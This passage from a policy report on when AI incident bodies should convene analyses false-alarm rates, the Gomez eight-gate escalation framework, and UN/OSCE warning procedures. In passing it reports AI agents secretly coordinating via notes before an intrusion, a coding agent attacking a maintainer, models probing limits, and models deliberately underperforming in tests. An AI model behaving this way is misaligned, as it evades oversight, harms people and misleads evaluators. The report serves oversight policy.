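| Dangerous cases missed | 10 | 19 |

After one check, about 1.8% of alarms are real. That is still seven times the 0.25% break-even point, so each alarm would justify a $20,000 meeting if the body could hold enough of them. But meeting over all 5,085 alarms would cost about $102 million, and members would stop attending long before the last meeting.

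A second check of the same quality raises the share of real alarms to 24%. This supports holding a cheap first-stage meeting, such as a short call in which a few duty officers look for independent evidence. If each call costs $500, calls about all 5,085 alarms cost $2.5 million and full meetings about the 331 that pass cost $6.6 million. The total is about $9 million, compared with $102 million for full meetings about every alarm.

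But the second check also means that the body misses 19 of the 100 dangerous cases instead of 10. Whether it should accept this depends on L. About 0.19% of the alarms that fail the second check are real. If L is $10 million, this is below the break-even point of 0.25%, so the duty officers can reasonably drop the matter. If L is $100 million, the break-even point falls to 0.025%, and dropping it would be a mistake. For the most serious kinds of warning sign, one alarm should therefore be enough for a full meeting, or the duty officers should at least keep the case open and check it again.

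This assumes the two checks fail for different reasons. Suppose both read the same faulty log, and half of the harmless cases that fool the first check also fool the second. The full committee would then receive 81 real cases and about 2,500 false ones, so only 3% of its cases would be real instead of 24%. If the two checks always agree, the second adds nothing and the share of real cases stays at 1.8%. Members may not know that the checks share a source of error, so they may mistake a single error for strong confirmation and order something drastic.

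Clean results from two checks are also much less reassuring than they look if both checks overlook the same kind of attack. Two engineers at one company who examine the same records and share the same innocent explanation provide little more than one opinion. The agreement between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's findings in July was more informative because each company had collected its own evidence.

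### Cheap meetings in missile warning

The US missile-warning system relied on frequent meetings that were easy to convene during the Cold War. Two senators described the system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Whenever a sensor showed something threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" to assess it. If the commander of NORAD, the North American air defence command, thought the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

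From January 1979 to June 1980 the duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America, or about seven conferences a day. In the same period there were four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences. The system could react to almost anything because the first meeting involved only people already on duty.

Its designers also made its sensors independent. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, while ground radars tracked the missile itself, so a natural event that caused a false reading in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. This mattered on 3 June 1980, when displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed missiles coming from submarines, and the Pentagon's displays later showed missiles too. Both command posts were receiving their numbers from the same equipment at NORAD,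 where a faulty chip was putting 2s in place of zeros, so the second set of displays did not confirm the first. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, and within minutes the officers at all the posts had concluded that the data were wrong.

The false alarm still led bomber crews to start their engines and a command aircraft in the Pacific to take off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because preparing it was a standard part of a threat assessment conference. The officer who called that conference did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. An AI body could make the same mistake if its meetings automatically triggered measures such as a public alert or an order to suspend a model.

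Escalating over a false alarm is not always a mistake. In March 1980 one of four Soviet training launches appeared to be heading towards North America, and officers held a five-minute threat assessment conference. A White House participant wrote in a memo, now at the National Security Archive, that the officers might have avoided the conference but were prudent to call it.

Others worried about the effect of so many false alerts. In November 1979, someone loaded a simulated attack into NORAD's computers and set one off. Afterwards, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The senators also asked whether the officers, who had handled the bad data well, could have recognised a real attack that began while they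 were still searching for the fault.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Repeated false alarms may make people ignore real ones, a concern often called the "cry wolf" effect. Much of the research on it concerns tornadoes, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. The findings conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, when the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between areas. These are large effects, and casualty records do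 not depend on anyone's memory. But the records do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the model left out.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The researchers urged significant caution about this result, partly because it was, to their knowledge, the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the two.

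Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched the answers to each county's warning record. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. The researchers concluded that a forecaster who is unsure whether to issue a warning should issue it.

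Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing, which is weaker evidence than casualty records or interviews soon after a storm. False alarms were also common almost everywhere in their sample. The average county false-alarm ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. With so few counties with low false-alarm ratios for comparison, an effect would have been harder to detect.

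In both surveys, people had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. Lim's respondents estimated a false alarm rate of 39% on average, less than half the true rate. In Trainor's survey, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 out of 10. If people do not notice false alarms, it is hard to see how those alarms could be eroding their trust. Something else about those counties may explain part of the result, or people may be learning from experience without being able to estimate the rate.

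Research on other hazards is no more consistent. In a survey of 419 residents of a Japanese prefecture after a storm in 2023, *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* found that believing false alarms were common had no significant effect on what people did. But in an online experiment described in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, participants who received many false forecasts of extreme seasons spent less on protection, while those whose forecasts often missed the extremes began to distrust the all-clear. A body that stays silent to protect its credibility can therefore lose it anyway, because people may stop believing that silence means safety.

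False alarms probably weaken the public's response somewhat, but not enough that a warning body should wait for certainty. People may also respond more slowly rather than not at all. In Lim's surveys, 58% of people said a false alarm would make them more likely to follow future warnings, but 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Nautilus describes a small town in Washington state where a dam siren went off falsely eight times in four years. One resident said that at the next alarm she would wait to find out whether it was real, though she would have an hour at most if the dam had failed.

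The most relevant evidence about professionals, such as the members of an escalation body, is more encouraging. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 automated warnings that two aircraft might get too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to the true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the aircraft. A committee that sees only what companies send it would not have this advantage. Fatigue from false alarms would probably also look different in a committee, with senior members sending deputies who lack the authority to decide anything.

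Some of the remedies are simple. An experiment at the University of Washington found that weather warnings worked best when they included a probability, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests*. A duty officer could likewise tell members that a sign has a 2% chance of being real and explain why that is enough for a call. If the sign turns out to be false, members will already know that this was the likely result and have less reason to think that the officer made a mistake. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that openness by warning agencies can reduce scepticism, so telling members how each alarm ended would also help.

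A body can also call fewer people. US forecasters used to issue tornado warnings for whole counties, and Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under them, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. In 2007 forecasters began warning only the area in a storm's path, which was expected to shrink the warned area by 70% to 75%. An AI body could likewise start by calling only the developer, the cloud provider and the agency whose systems are exposed, and call the other members once those three have found something.

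## Which signs should bring a body together before harm is confirmed?

A body should convene at once, even before anyone gets hurt, if an AI system has given someone expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or if a developer can't be sure it can stop its own system. Most other early signs, including near misses and dangerous abilities found in testing, justify a smaller first step, such as a short call among duty officers.

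The three signs come from Gomez and colleagues, who wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident should be escalated beyond one country's authorities. They chose the eight from 27 candidates found in AI law, incident databases and the alarm systems of other fields.

An incident passes through the criteria in a fixed order and ends with one of three outcomes. "Escalate" starts an international response, and "alert" sends other countries information or offers of help. "Discard" means no international response, though national authorities may still have work to do. A national body could use most of the same criteria, treating "escalate" as a reason to convene and "alert" as a reason to inform its members.

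### The eight gates

| Gate | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Continue | Discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Does one of the three immediate conditions hold? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the group as one | Assess it alone |
| 5a | Has harm of a recognised kind occurred? | Go to 5b | Go to 6 |
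| 5b | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Does its spread call for international coordination? | Escalate or alert | Continue |
| 7 | Does permanent damage have effects in other countries? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Was it a serious near miss that could happen elsewhere? | Alert | Discard |

At Gate 1, the assessor records high, medium or low confidence that AI played a part. The assessor doesn't need proof, and keeps a low-confidence case open while someone investigates. Gate 2 exists because many laws exclude military or national-security systems. The researchers propose no exclusions themselves, so every case passes Gate 2 as written.

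At gate 4 the assessor looks for earlier incidents or near misses with the same root cause. The cause may be technical (the same model or dataset), contextual (the same kind of use or affected group) or a capability (the same behaviour in different models). Incidents count if they occurred within about 30 days for a technical cause, 60 for a contextual one and 90 for a capability. The assessor then adds up their harms and treats the group as a single incident from there on.

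Gate 5b uses a five-level scale: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A severe rating in one category of harm is enough to escalate, but substantial ratings in several categories are not.

An incident below that bar can still escalate at gate 6 because of how it spreads. Confirmed harm in two countries is enough. If the harm is in one country but spreading towards others, the incident escalates if stopping it would need another country's help or the damage can't be undone. Otherwise, it produces an alert. Read literally, this gate is too loose because it has no minimum severity. A chatbot that misquoted a refund policy to one customer in France and another in Germany would trigger an international response. Requiring at least severity level 3 would fix most of this.

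Gate 7 is for permanent damage that has stopped spreading. The assessor asks whether anyone can halt the process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the weights and data, and whether society can return to its earlier state. For each question, D is the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 to 1. If control is permanently lost, D is also 1 for the later questions. Nobody can measure D well in the first hours, so the assessor starts with the highest value that fits the first reports and revises it as more facts come in.

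Gate 8 applies to a near miss only if the averted harm would have reached level 4 and the same fault could plausibly exist in other developers' systems or in other countries.

### The three conditions that do not wait for harm

Gate 3 works like the World Health Organization's list of diseases that countries must always report. Gomez and colleagues justify it with three conditions that must all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and possibly irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

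A meeting is needed because no single party may have both the full picture and the power to act. For example, a developer may see only a conversation about making a nerve agent, while the police may find only the laboratory.

Requiring that harm be likely makes sense for mobilising several governments, but it is stricter than necessary for a first meeting that takes little effort.

All three conditions are worded loosely enough that people could disagree about whether they have been met when a decision is urgent. The theft condition, for example, applies to a model whose abilities, without safeguards, would bring a "significant uplift in misuse risk". An engineer who discovers a theft at night can't work out before morning whether the stolen model fits that description. The developer could classify each model when training ends, so that the engineer only has to look it up.

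The control condition is met when the developer lacks a *confirmed* ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system. Doubt is therefore a reason to escalate, which is sensible for a runaway agent. But no developer can shut down an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, so on a literal reading every such model meets the condition from the day of its release.

The same condition would probably have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time before 19 July and did stop them once it understood what they were doing. The US federal definition of a control incident, a significant uninstructed action that breaks the operator's limits, fits that case better because it depends on what the agent did.

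### Ten incidents put through the gates

The researchers tried their criteria on ten incidents. Five escalated, two produced alerts and three ended in discard.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding gate |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | 5b |
| Grok sexualised deepfakes | Escalate | 6 |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | 8 |
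| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | 6 |
| Coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | 8 |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | 1 |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | 2 |
| School shooting in Canada after OpenAI flagged the attacker's chats | Discard | 1 |
| Russian military intelligence influence campaign | Escalate | 5b |
| Russian-linked poisoning of AI training data | Escalate | 5b |

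The Grok deepfakes show why it helps to assess related incidents as a group. The researchers rated a single image at severity 2 or 3, which is below the threshold, so a body that judged the images one by one would only record each one.

Taken together, the images pass gate 1 because Grok clearly made them, and nothing excludes them at gate 2. Gate 3 does not apply because the case involves no weapon, stolen weights or loss of control. At gate 4 the assessor combines the images because they share both a capability and a pattern of use. At gate 5a the assessor finds harm to privacy and rights, along with toxic content. The group scores only 3 at gate 5b, still one level short of escalation. The case escalates at gate 6 because the harm had reached at least twelve jurisdictions. It would also have escalated at gate 7, since nobody can recall the images.

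Counting thousands of images together therefore did not raise the case above the severity threshold, although Gomez and colleagues put the combined severity at 4 or 5 elsewhere in the paper. The scale measures deaths, financial loss and other tangible damage better than humiliation or distress. It also does not account for who the victims are, even though nearly a tenth of the content recovered by the research group AI Forensics showed minors in sexual activities. Gomez and colleagues admit that the severity threshold hardly works for this kind of harm.

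The result is weaker as an early warning than it looks. Two confirmed victims in two countries would have met the test at gate 6, probably very early on. But the researchers relied on the fact that regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, and by then everyone who needed a warning already knew. To act sooner, a body would have had to count victims itself or monitor the rate at which Grok was posting images.

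One of the three discarded cases was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, which Indian authorities broke up in November 2025. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that AI had helped. The researchers discarded the case at gate 1, although their own rule for unclear cases would have kept it open, and they ask whether the gate needs a "hold for investigation" status. It does, because the response depended on whether AI had helped. In a variant where AI had helped to make the ricin, the case escalated immediately at gate 3, the strongest response. Only Indian investigators and an AI company could establish whether AI had helped, but a duty officer could at least ask the main developers to check their records.

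The military case would have scored 5, the highest severity of the ten cases. The researchers discarded it because it was military, although their gate 2 excludes nothing. They suggest recording such cases and referring them to defence bodies.

In the Canadian case, OpenAI had closed a user's account over violent activity but allegedly did not alert the police, because it judged that the danger fell below its threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out the shooting. Gomez and colleagues cite this as an example of the harm that waiting can do, yet their gates exclude it because AI did not cause the attack. Excluding it seems right for an international AI body, since the warning was about one person and the local police needed it.

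One of the alerts is also hard to reconcile with the written criteria. After a volunteer rejected the coding agent's work, the agent researched him and published an attack on him. The researchers decided that the control condition did not apply because the developer could still intervene. But nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so it is unclear who could have confirmed that the developer was able to intervene.

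Finding these mismatches is a good reason to run such an exercise, but they also mean that the verdicts reflect the researchers' judgement as much as their criteria. The same researchers wrote the gates, picked the cases, answered the questions and decided whether the answers looked sensible. They acknowledge that other assessors might answer differently, and recommend exercises with policymakers and developers.

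Two further limits matter more for early warning. Gate 3, the part of the framework designed for acting before harm, remains almost untested. It decided none of the ten real cases and came into play only in imagined variants. It escalated the version of the ricin plot in which AI had helped, and the researchers thought it might apply if the coding agent had turned to cyberattacks on individuals. The researchers also chose notable incidents, so their results don't show how many ordinary ones would escalate. Putting a random sample of entries from the AI Incident Database through the gates would give a first estimate of the false-alarm rate.

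### Why existing law misses early signs

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in existing rules that cause serious incidents to be missed. The rules apply only after harm is confirmed, treat each incident in isolation, rely on legal tests that nobody can apply quickly, and are written as if every incident has a beginning and an end. The short version of their work groups all four together, while the long version presents the last as a separate finding.

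The complaint about confirmed harm holds for California's law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, under which loss of control or theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another kind of incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law lists expert help with a CBRN weapon among the things that can create such a risk, but a model that gave this help would not have caused a reportable incident until harm followed.

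The researchers sometimes misstate this law by writing that a theft leading to property damage would also count. They cite a section of California's Labor Code that covers reports by employees. The definition for developers' own reports is in a different code and does not mention property damage from theft. The mistake is understandable, because Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm briefing, also quotes a definition that refers to "foundation" models, while the one for developers refers to "frontier" models. The correct definition is narrower, which strengthens the researchers' criticism.

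SB 53 also requires a developer to give urgent notice when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This has limited preventive use, because in most cases an event must involve harm to count as a critical safety incident. The exception is a model that deceives its developer. The law excludes only deception in tests designed to provoke it, so deception that turned up in a test of something else, such as hacking skill, could still qualify.

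The EU AI Act requires providers to report only after harm has occurred, though they may still be unsure whether AI caused it. Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed outcomes, so it does not cover a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone. Under *Article 73*, a provider must report once it has found a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and after a death mere suspicion is enough.

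An infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights is, on paper, the earliest trigger among the Act's listed outcomes, because it can happen before anyone suffers measurable damage. It is also the hardest to use, because somebody would first have to list the relevant obligations, decide what counts as a breach of each, and work out what a breach would look like in a developer's data. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable stand-ins for such legal terms before an incident and testing them on real cases.

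Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents under a separate article, and the European Commission (2025) left that duty out of its draft guidance on Article 73. These developers are the most likely to see one of the three immediate signs.

The criticism that incidents are judged one at a time is also mostly right. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident", and the EU's definition refers to "an incident or malfunctioning". The AI Act separately requires reports of a "widespread infringement" of laws that protect individuals. This may catch some patterns, but only for high-risk systems and only where someone can identify a breach of law. EU financial firms, by contrast, must already count related computer failures together over a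 rolling six months.

### Grouping incidents that surface late

Incidents are often discovered too late for the time limits at gate 4. On 28 September 2026, Anthropic discovered that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A 90-day window ending that day starts on 30 June, so it includes the Hugging Face intrusion but excludes the 18 June break-in at the Australian health portal, even though all three incidents happened within about a month of each other. A body should therefore measure the time between the incidents themselves, regardless of when it learns of them, and reopen old cases when a related one appears.

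The Russian influence campaign posed a similar problem. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected its parts months or years after the individual incidents, and the framework has no way to reopen an expired window. A shared adversary linked the parts, but that is not one of the root causes at gate 4. Most of the parts also left no useful trace in any AI developer's systems.

A single developer can reliably match only technical causes, because it sees only its own models. Finding the same behaviour in several companies' models requires a body that receives reports from all of them. Even that body will miss some links, because more than a third of recent incidents in public records have no known developer.

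### Watching for a rise in harms with no clear start

Some harms have no clear start or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly half a million people, show possible signs of serious mental distress such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000, and a milder potential in one in 50 to one in 70.

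Gate 6 would trigger escalation every day for a harm that is always spreading and always international. A permanent alarm is useless, but ignoring the harm would mean missing a sudden deterioration. Gomez and colleagues propose a method from finance, where firms expect some fraud and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and set how large an increase triggers a report.

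A body that wants early warning should ask the developer for separate figures for the groups most at risk, because a sharp rise in one group may not show in the total. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users and flags 0.07% of them, or 7,000 people. Chance alone would move that number by about 84 in a typical week (the square root of 7,000). Now suppose the number flagged among 100,000 teenage users doubles from 70 to 140. The total rises by only 1%, which is within ordinary variation, but the increase among teenagers is more than eight times the typical variation for that group.

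The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. If each month's rate is compared with the previous month's and the tolerance is 10%, a steady rise of 3% a month will never trigger a report, yet the rate will double in two years. Comparing each month's rate with a fixed year's as well would solve this.

The main objection is that whoever chooses the baseline appears to be declaring a certain amount of harm acceptable. If OpenAI's current rate became the baseline, half a million distressed people a week would count as normal. A careless company would also start with a higher baseline than a careful one, so it could cause more harm before anyone asked questions. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, agree that acceptable baselines still need to be defined. Developers currently set them by default, each using its own categories, so their figures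 can't be compared.

Part of the objection goes away if the baseline is used only to detect change. A sudden rise would trigger a meeting, while a regulator, advised by clinicians, would set a separate limit on the absolute level. A company could stay well within its tolerance for change and still break that limit. Measurement is the harder problem, because a bank knows how much money it has lost to fraud, but a chatbot company has to guess at people's mental state from what they type. A rise may reflect a new detection tool or distressing news, and the body would have to rule those out at its first meeting.

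### Signs that appear before any incident

The flowchart starts with the words "incident detected", so it has no place for many of the earliest signs.

| Early sign | Who could see it first | Result under the eight gates |
|---|---|---|
| A test before release shows a jump in a dangerous ability | The developer, and outside testers with access | None |
| A model probes its limits without breaking them | The developer's monitoring staff | None |
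| A model hides its abilities in tests | The developer and outside testers, if they compare results | None |
| An agent breaks its limits but the developer can still stop it | The developer or the victim | Usually an alert at most, unless the harm is severe or crosses a border |

Gomez and colleagues left out most hazards on purpose, because assessing one means estimating the probability of a harm that has not happened. They also distrust one-off test results, since some models have deliberately underperformed in evaluations. These are good reasons not to mobilise several governments over a test score, but weaker reasons for a national body to ignore one. A duty officer deciding whether to make a $500 call needs only a rough estimate of the probability. And because models may underperform in tests, a result that does show a dangerous ability is more worrying.

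Leaving out probing is harder to defend. In their own review of incident databases, the researchers write that a model probing what it can reach and what goes unnoticed may be the most important early warning of a loss of control. Yet this probing would not trigger any of their gates. The notes that OpenAI's agents left each other weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion were a similar sign.

SB 53 already provides part of a trigger for dangerous abilities, because it requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A body could ask developers to notify it on the day a model crosses one. Developers can check this from their own test results, without evidence of harm in the outside world. Crossing a threshold before release would not pass the three-part test for immediate escalation, because the developer still holds the model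 and there is usually time to act. But a meeting can achieve the most before release, since nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published.

The thresholds would have to apply during training and testing as well as at release, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that the public could not yet use. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, but that is too slow for this purpose. OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in 60 days after the first note on the server, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries.

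Developers see nearly all of these signs first and have the least reason to report them. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and cite it as an argument for mandatory reporting, which counts against The Future Society's suggestion that reports of early signs should be voluntary. Enforcing a legal duty would still require somebody to notice when a developer stayed silent. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A developer could also raise its own threshold just before a model reached it. SB 53 would require the developer to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but the model may be released before then.

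## How have the UN and the OSCE handled early warning of conflict?

The UN and the OSCE have made it fairly easy to call a meeting about a threatened conflict, but governments have mostly called them after fighting began, and the meetings have seldom led to quick action. The OSCE, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, has 57 member states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. It takes most decisions by consensus, so a single state can block them. Its members therefore wrote procedures that let a few states, or one official, call a meeting of all members without consensus.

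| Procedure | Who can start it | What must follow | What nobody can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 35 | Any UN member state | A Security Council meeting | A resolution, which five states can veto |
| UN Charter, Article 99 | The UN secretary-general | A Security Council meeting | A resolution, which five states can veto |
| Vienna Document (OSCE) | Any OSCE state worried about another's troops | An explanation within 48 hours, then meetings on request | An honest answer, or attendance |
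| Berlin mechanism (OSCE) | One state with the support of 12 others | An emergency meeting within days | A decision without consensus |
| Moscow Mechanism (OSCE) | One state with the support of nine others, in serious cases | A fact-finding mission | Entry to the country |
| Formal early warning (OSCE) | The High Commissioner on National Minorities | A place on the agenda of the next Permanent Council meeting | Any action |

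### Articles 35 and 99 of the UN Charter

Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any member bring a dispute, or a situation that might lead to one, before the Security Council. The Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting. Because the decision to discuss the matter is procedural, the five permanent members can't veto it, though they can veto any action that follows.

Article 99 gives a similar power to the secretary-general, who runs the UN's staff. He may raise any matter that "in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security, according to the United Nations' *Note to Correspondents* (2023). He can therefore act before a conflict starts and needs almost no proof, but secretaries-general have used the power rarely and late. António Guterres's letter of 6 December 2023 about the war between Israel and Hamas was only the fourth explicit use and the first since 1989,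 according to JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024). The earlier three were about the Congo in 1960, the seizure of the US embassy in Iran in 1979 and Lebanon's civil war in 1989. (ThePrint points to a 1971 report on East Pakistan that also mentioned the article, so the total depends on what counts as invoking it.) Each time, the violence or, in Iran, the hostage-taking had already started.

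Guterres wrote to the Council 60 days after the Hamas attack of 7 October, when every member already knew about the war. *UN Secretary-General Explicitly Invokes Article 99 Regarding Situation in Gaza* (Han, 2023) explains that he wanted to press members to call for a humanitarian ceasefire. The Council met two days later, and the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution. The Council had responded within days in the three earlier cases, but *Guterres invokes Article 99 in the UN Charter* (International Intrigue, 2023) attributes this to secretaries-general "pushing on an open door". If so, those quick responses are weak evidence for the power of Article 99 itself.

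Invoking Article 99 also implies that the Council hasn't been doing its job, and a secretary-general who invokes it without result looks weaker. He can usually speak to governments privately instead, so four uses in 78 years doesn't mean there were only four warnings. Still, the article is only a power to convene. It sets no condition under which he must use it, so each time he has to decide whether the matter is worth the political risk. The director of an AI body with the same discretion would probably hesitate too.

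### Forty-eight hours to explain

The Vienna Document is an agreement among OSCE states to be open about their armed forces. Since 1990 it has let any of them ask another to explain military activity that is unusual, unscheduled, militarily significant and away from the troops' normal peacetime bases. The other state has 48 hours to reply. The asking state can then request a meeting with that state, and either can request one with all OSCE members, according to an OSCE guide (2011). The chair should arrange each meeting within 48 hours, so the whole organisation could be discussing the matter six days after the first question.

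States used the procedure seven times between 1991 and 2008. Austria and Italy asked Yugoslavia about army units in Slovenia on the day fighting broke out there. In May 2008 Georgia questioned Russia about a drone incident over Abkhazia, a breakaway Georgian region, and Russia sent Georgia two questions of its own. Both countries replied and met, and the whole membership then discussed all three complaints. The two countries were at war about ten weeks later.

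On 11 February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia to state the purpose and exact location of its forces near the Ukrainian border and in occupied Crimea, which units and equipment were involved, and when the activity would end, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Two days later Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had not responded and asked for a meeting within 48 hours, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*. Russia replied on 14 February, after the deadline, but did not explain its forces' presence. It said it was conducting no significant military activity, so the procedure Ukraine had used did not apply and Russia would not attend any meetings, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*.

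The other states held the joint session without Russia on 18 February, six days before it invaded Ukraine. According to the U.S. Mission to the OSCE's *U.S. Statement for the Vienna Document Joint PC-FSC Chapter III Meeting* (2022), the American ambassador estimated at the session that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January.

Under this procedure, the state under suspicion can claim that its own activity isn't significant enough to need explaining. An AI developer could do the same under the US federal definition of a control incident, which covers only "significant" uninstructed actions. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide whether a question needs an answer.

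The deadline has some value even if the state never answers, because silence is evidence about its plans. Suppose officials think an attack is 20% likely, that a state planning one would ignore their question 60% of the time, and that an innocent state would ignore it 10% of the time. Silence then raises the probability of an attack to 60% (0.12 of the 0.20 total probability of silence). Western governments learned little from Russia's missed deadline because they could already see its troops. A body asking a developer about events inside the developer's computers would often have much less other evidence, so it would learn more from silence.

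A cooperative answer can mislead, though. Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia used the procedure to ask Belarus about a large exercise it was holding with Russia. Belarus denied that the procedure applied, but it came to the meeting on 14 February and declared itself ready for "mutually respectful dialogue" (Belarus's delegation to the OSCE, *Statement by the delegation of Belarus*, 2022). Lithuania's delegation to the OSCE (2022) welcomed Belarus's willingness to talk and contrasted it with Russia's conduct. Ten days after the meeting, Russian forces attacked Ukraine from Belarusian territory.

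### Forcing a meeting without consensus

Foreign ministers adopted the Berlin mechanism in June 1991, when the OSCE was still a series of conferences called the CSCE. A state that sees an emergency developing asks the state involved for clarification, which is due within 48 hours. If that doesn't resolve the matter, either state can request an emergency meeting. If 12 other states support the request within 48 hours, the chair must schedule the meeting for two to three days later.

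The mechanism's best feature is a clause in the CSCE's *Summary of Conclusions* (1991) that stops anyone from postponing or preventing the meeting by disputing the facts or the reasons for holding it, so states have to argue at the meeting about whether there really is an emergency. The ministers also made the mechanism hard to abuse. A state must explain why the matter is urgent, and it can't request another meeting on the same subject before the next regular one. The agenda has a single item that nobody can amend, and the meeting normally ends within two days.

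The process can take up to a week, with 48 hours for the reply, 48 for gathering support and 72 for notice. That is longer than the entire hypothetical incident involving the self-copying AI agent, in which help came too late for the hospital. An AI body could keep the rule about disputed facts but would need a much shorter timetable.

Luxembourg used the mechanism over Yugoslavia eight days after its adoption. Senior officials met five days after the request and offered a mission to help with negotiations. They held four more emergency meetings by November, but the war spread. A lack of information is unlikely to explain the failure, since the ministers who adopted the mechanism in Berlin had discussed Yugoslavia at the same meeting and expressed their "friendly concern". The other four recorded uses concerned Bosnia (twice), Nagorno-Karabakh and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Fighting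 had already begun in every case. The timetable was not always met either. Azerbaijan first asked for a meeting about Nagorno-Karabakh on 6 April 1993 and got one on 26 April.

The OSCE's 2011 guide lists no use of the mechanism after 1999. This is little evidence of the mechanism's quality, because since the early 1990s the member states have also had a permanent council in Vienna that meets regularly and can hold emergency sessions. Any ambassador can raise a concern there without gathering 12 supporters. An AI body that met regularly would likewise have less need for special rules for calling a meeting, at least for warning signs that can wait a few days.

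The OSCE procedure that most resembles AI incident reporting is a more discouraging precedent. Each state names a contact point for hazardous military incidents and is supposed to tell the others promptly when one occurs, so that nobody mistakes an accident for an attack. By 2011 the OSCE had no record of any state reporting an incident this way. Governments may have preferred other channels, such as hotlines, but they also had little reason to disclose an embarrassing accident. AI developers would be similarly tempted to keep quiet about near misses if reporting were voluntary.

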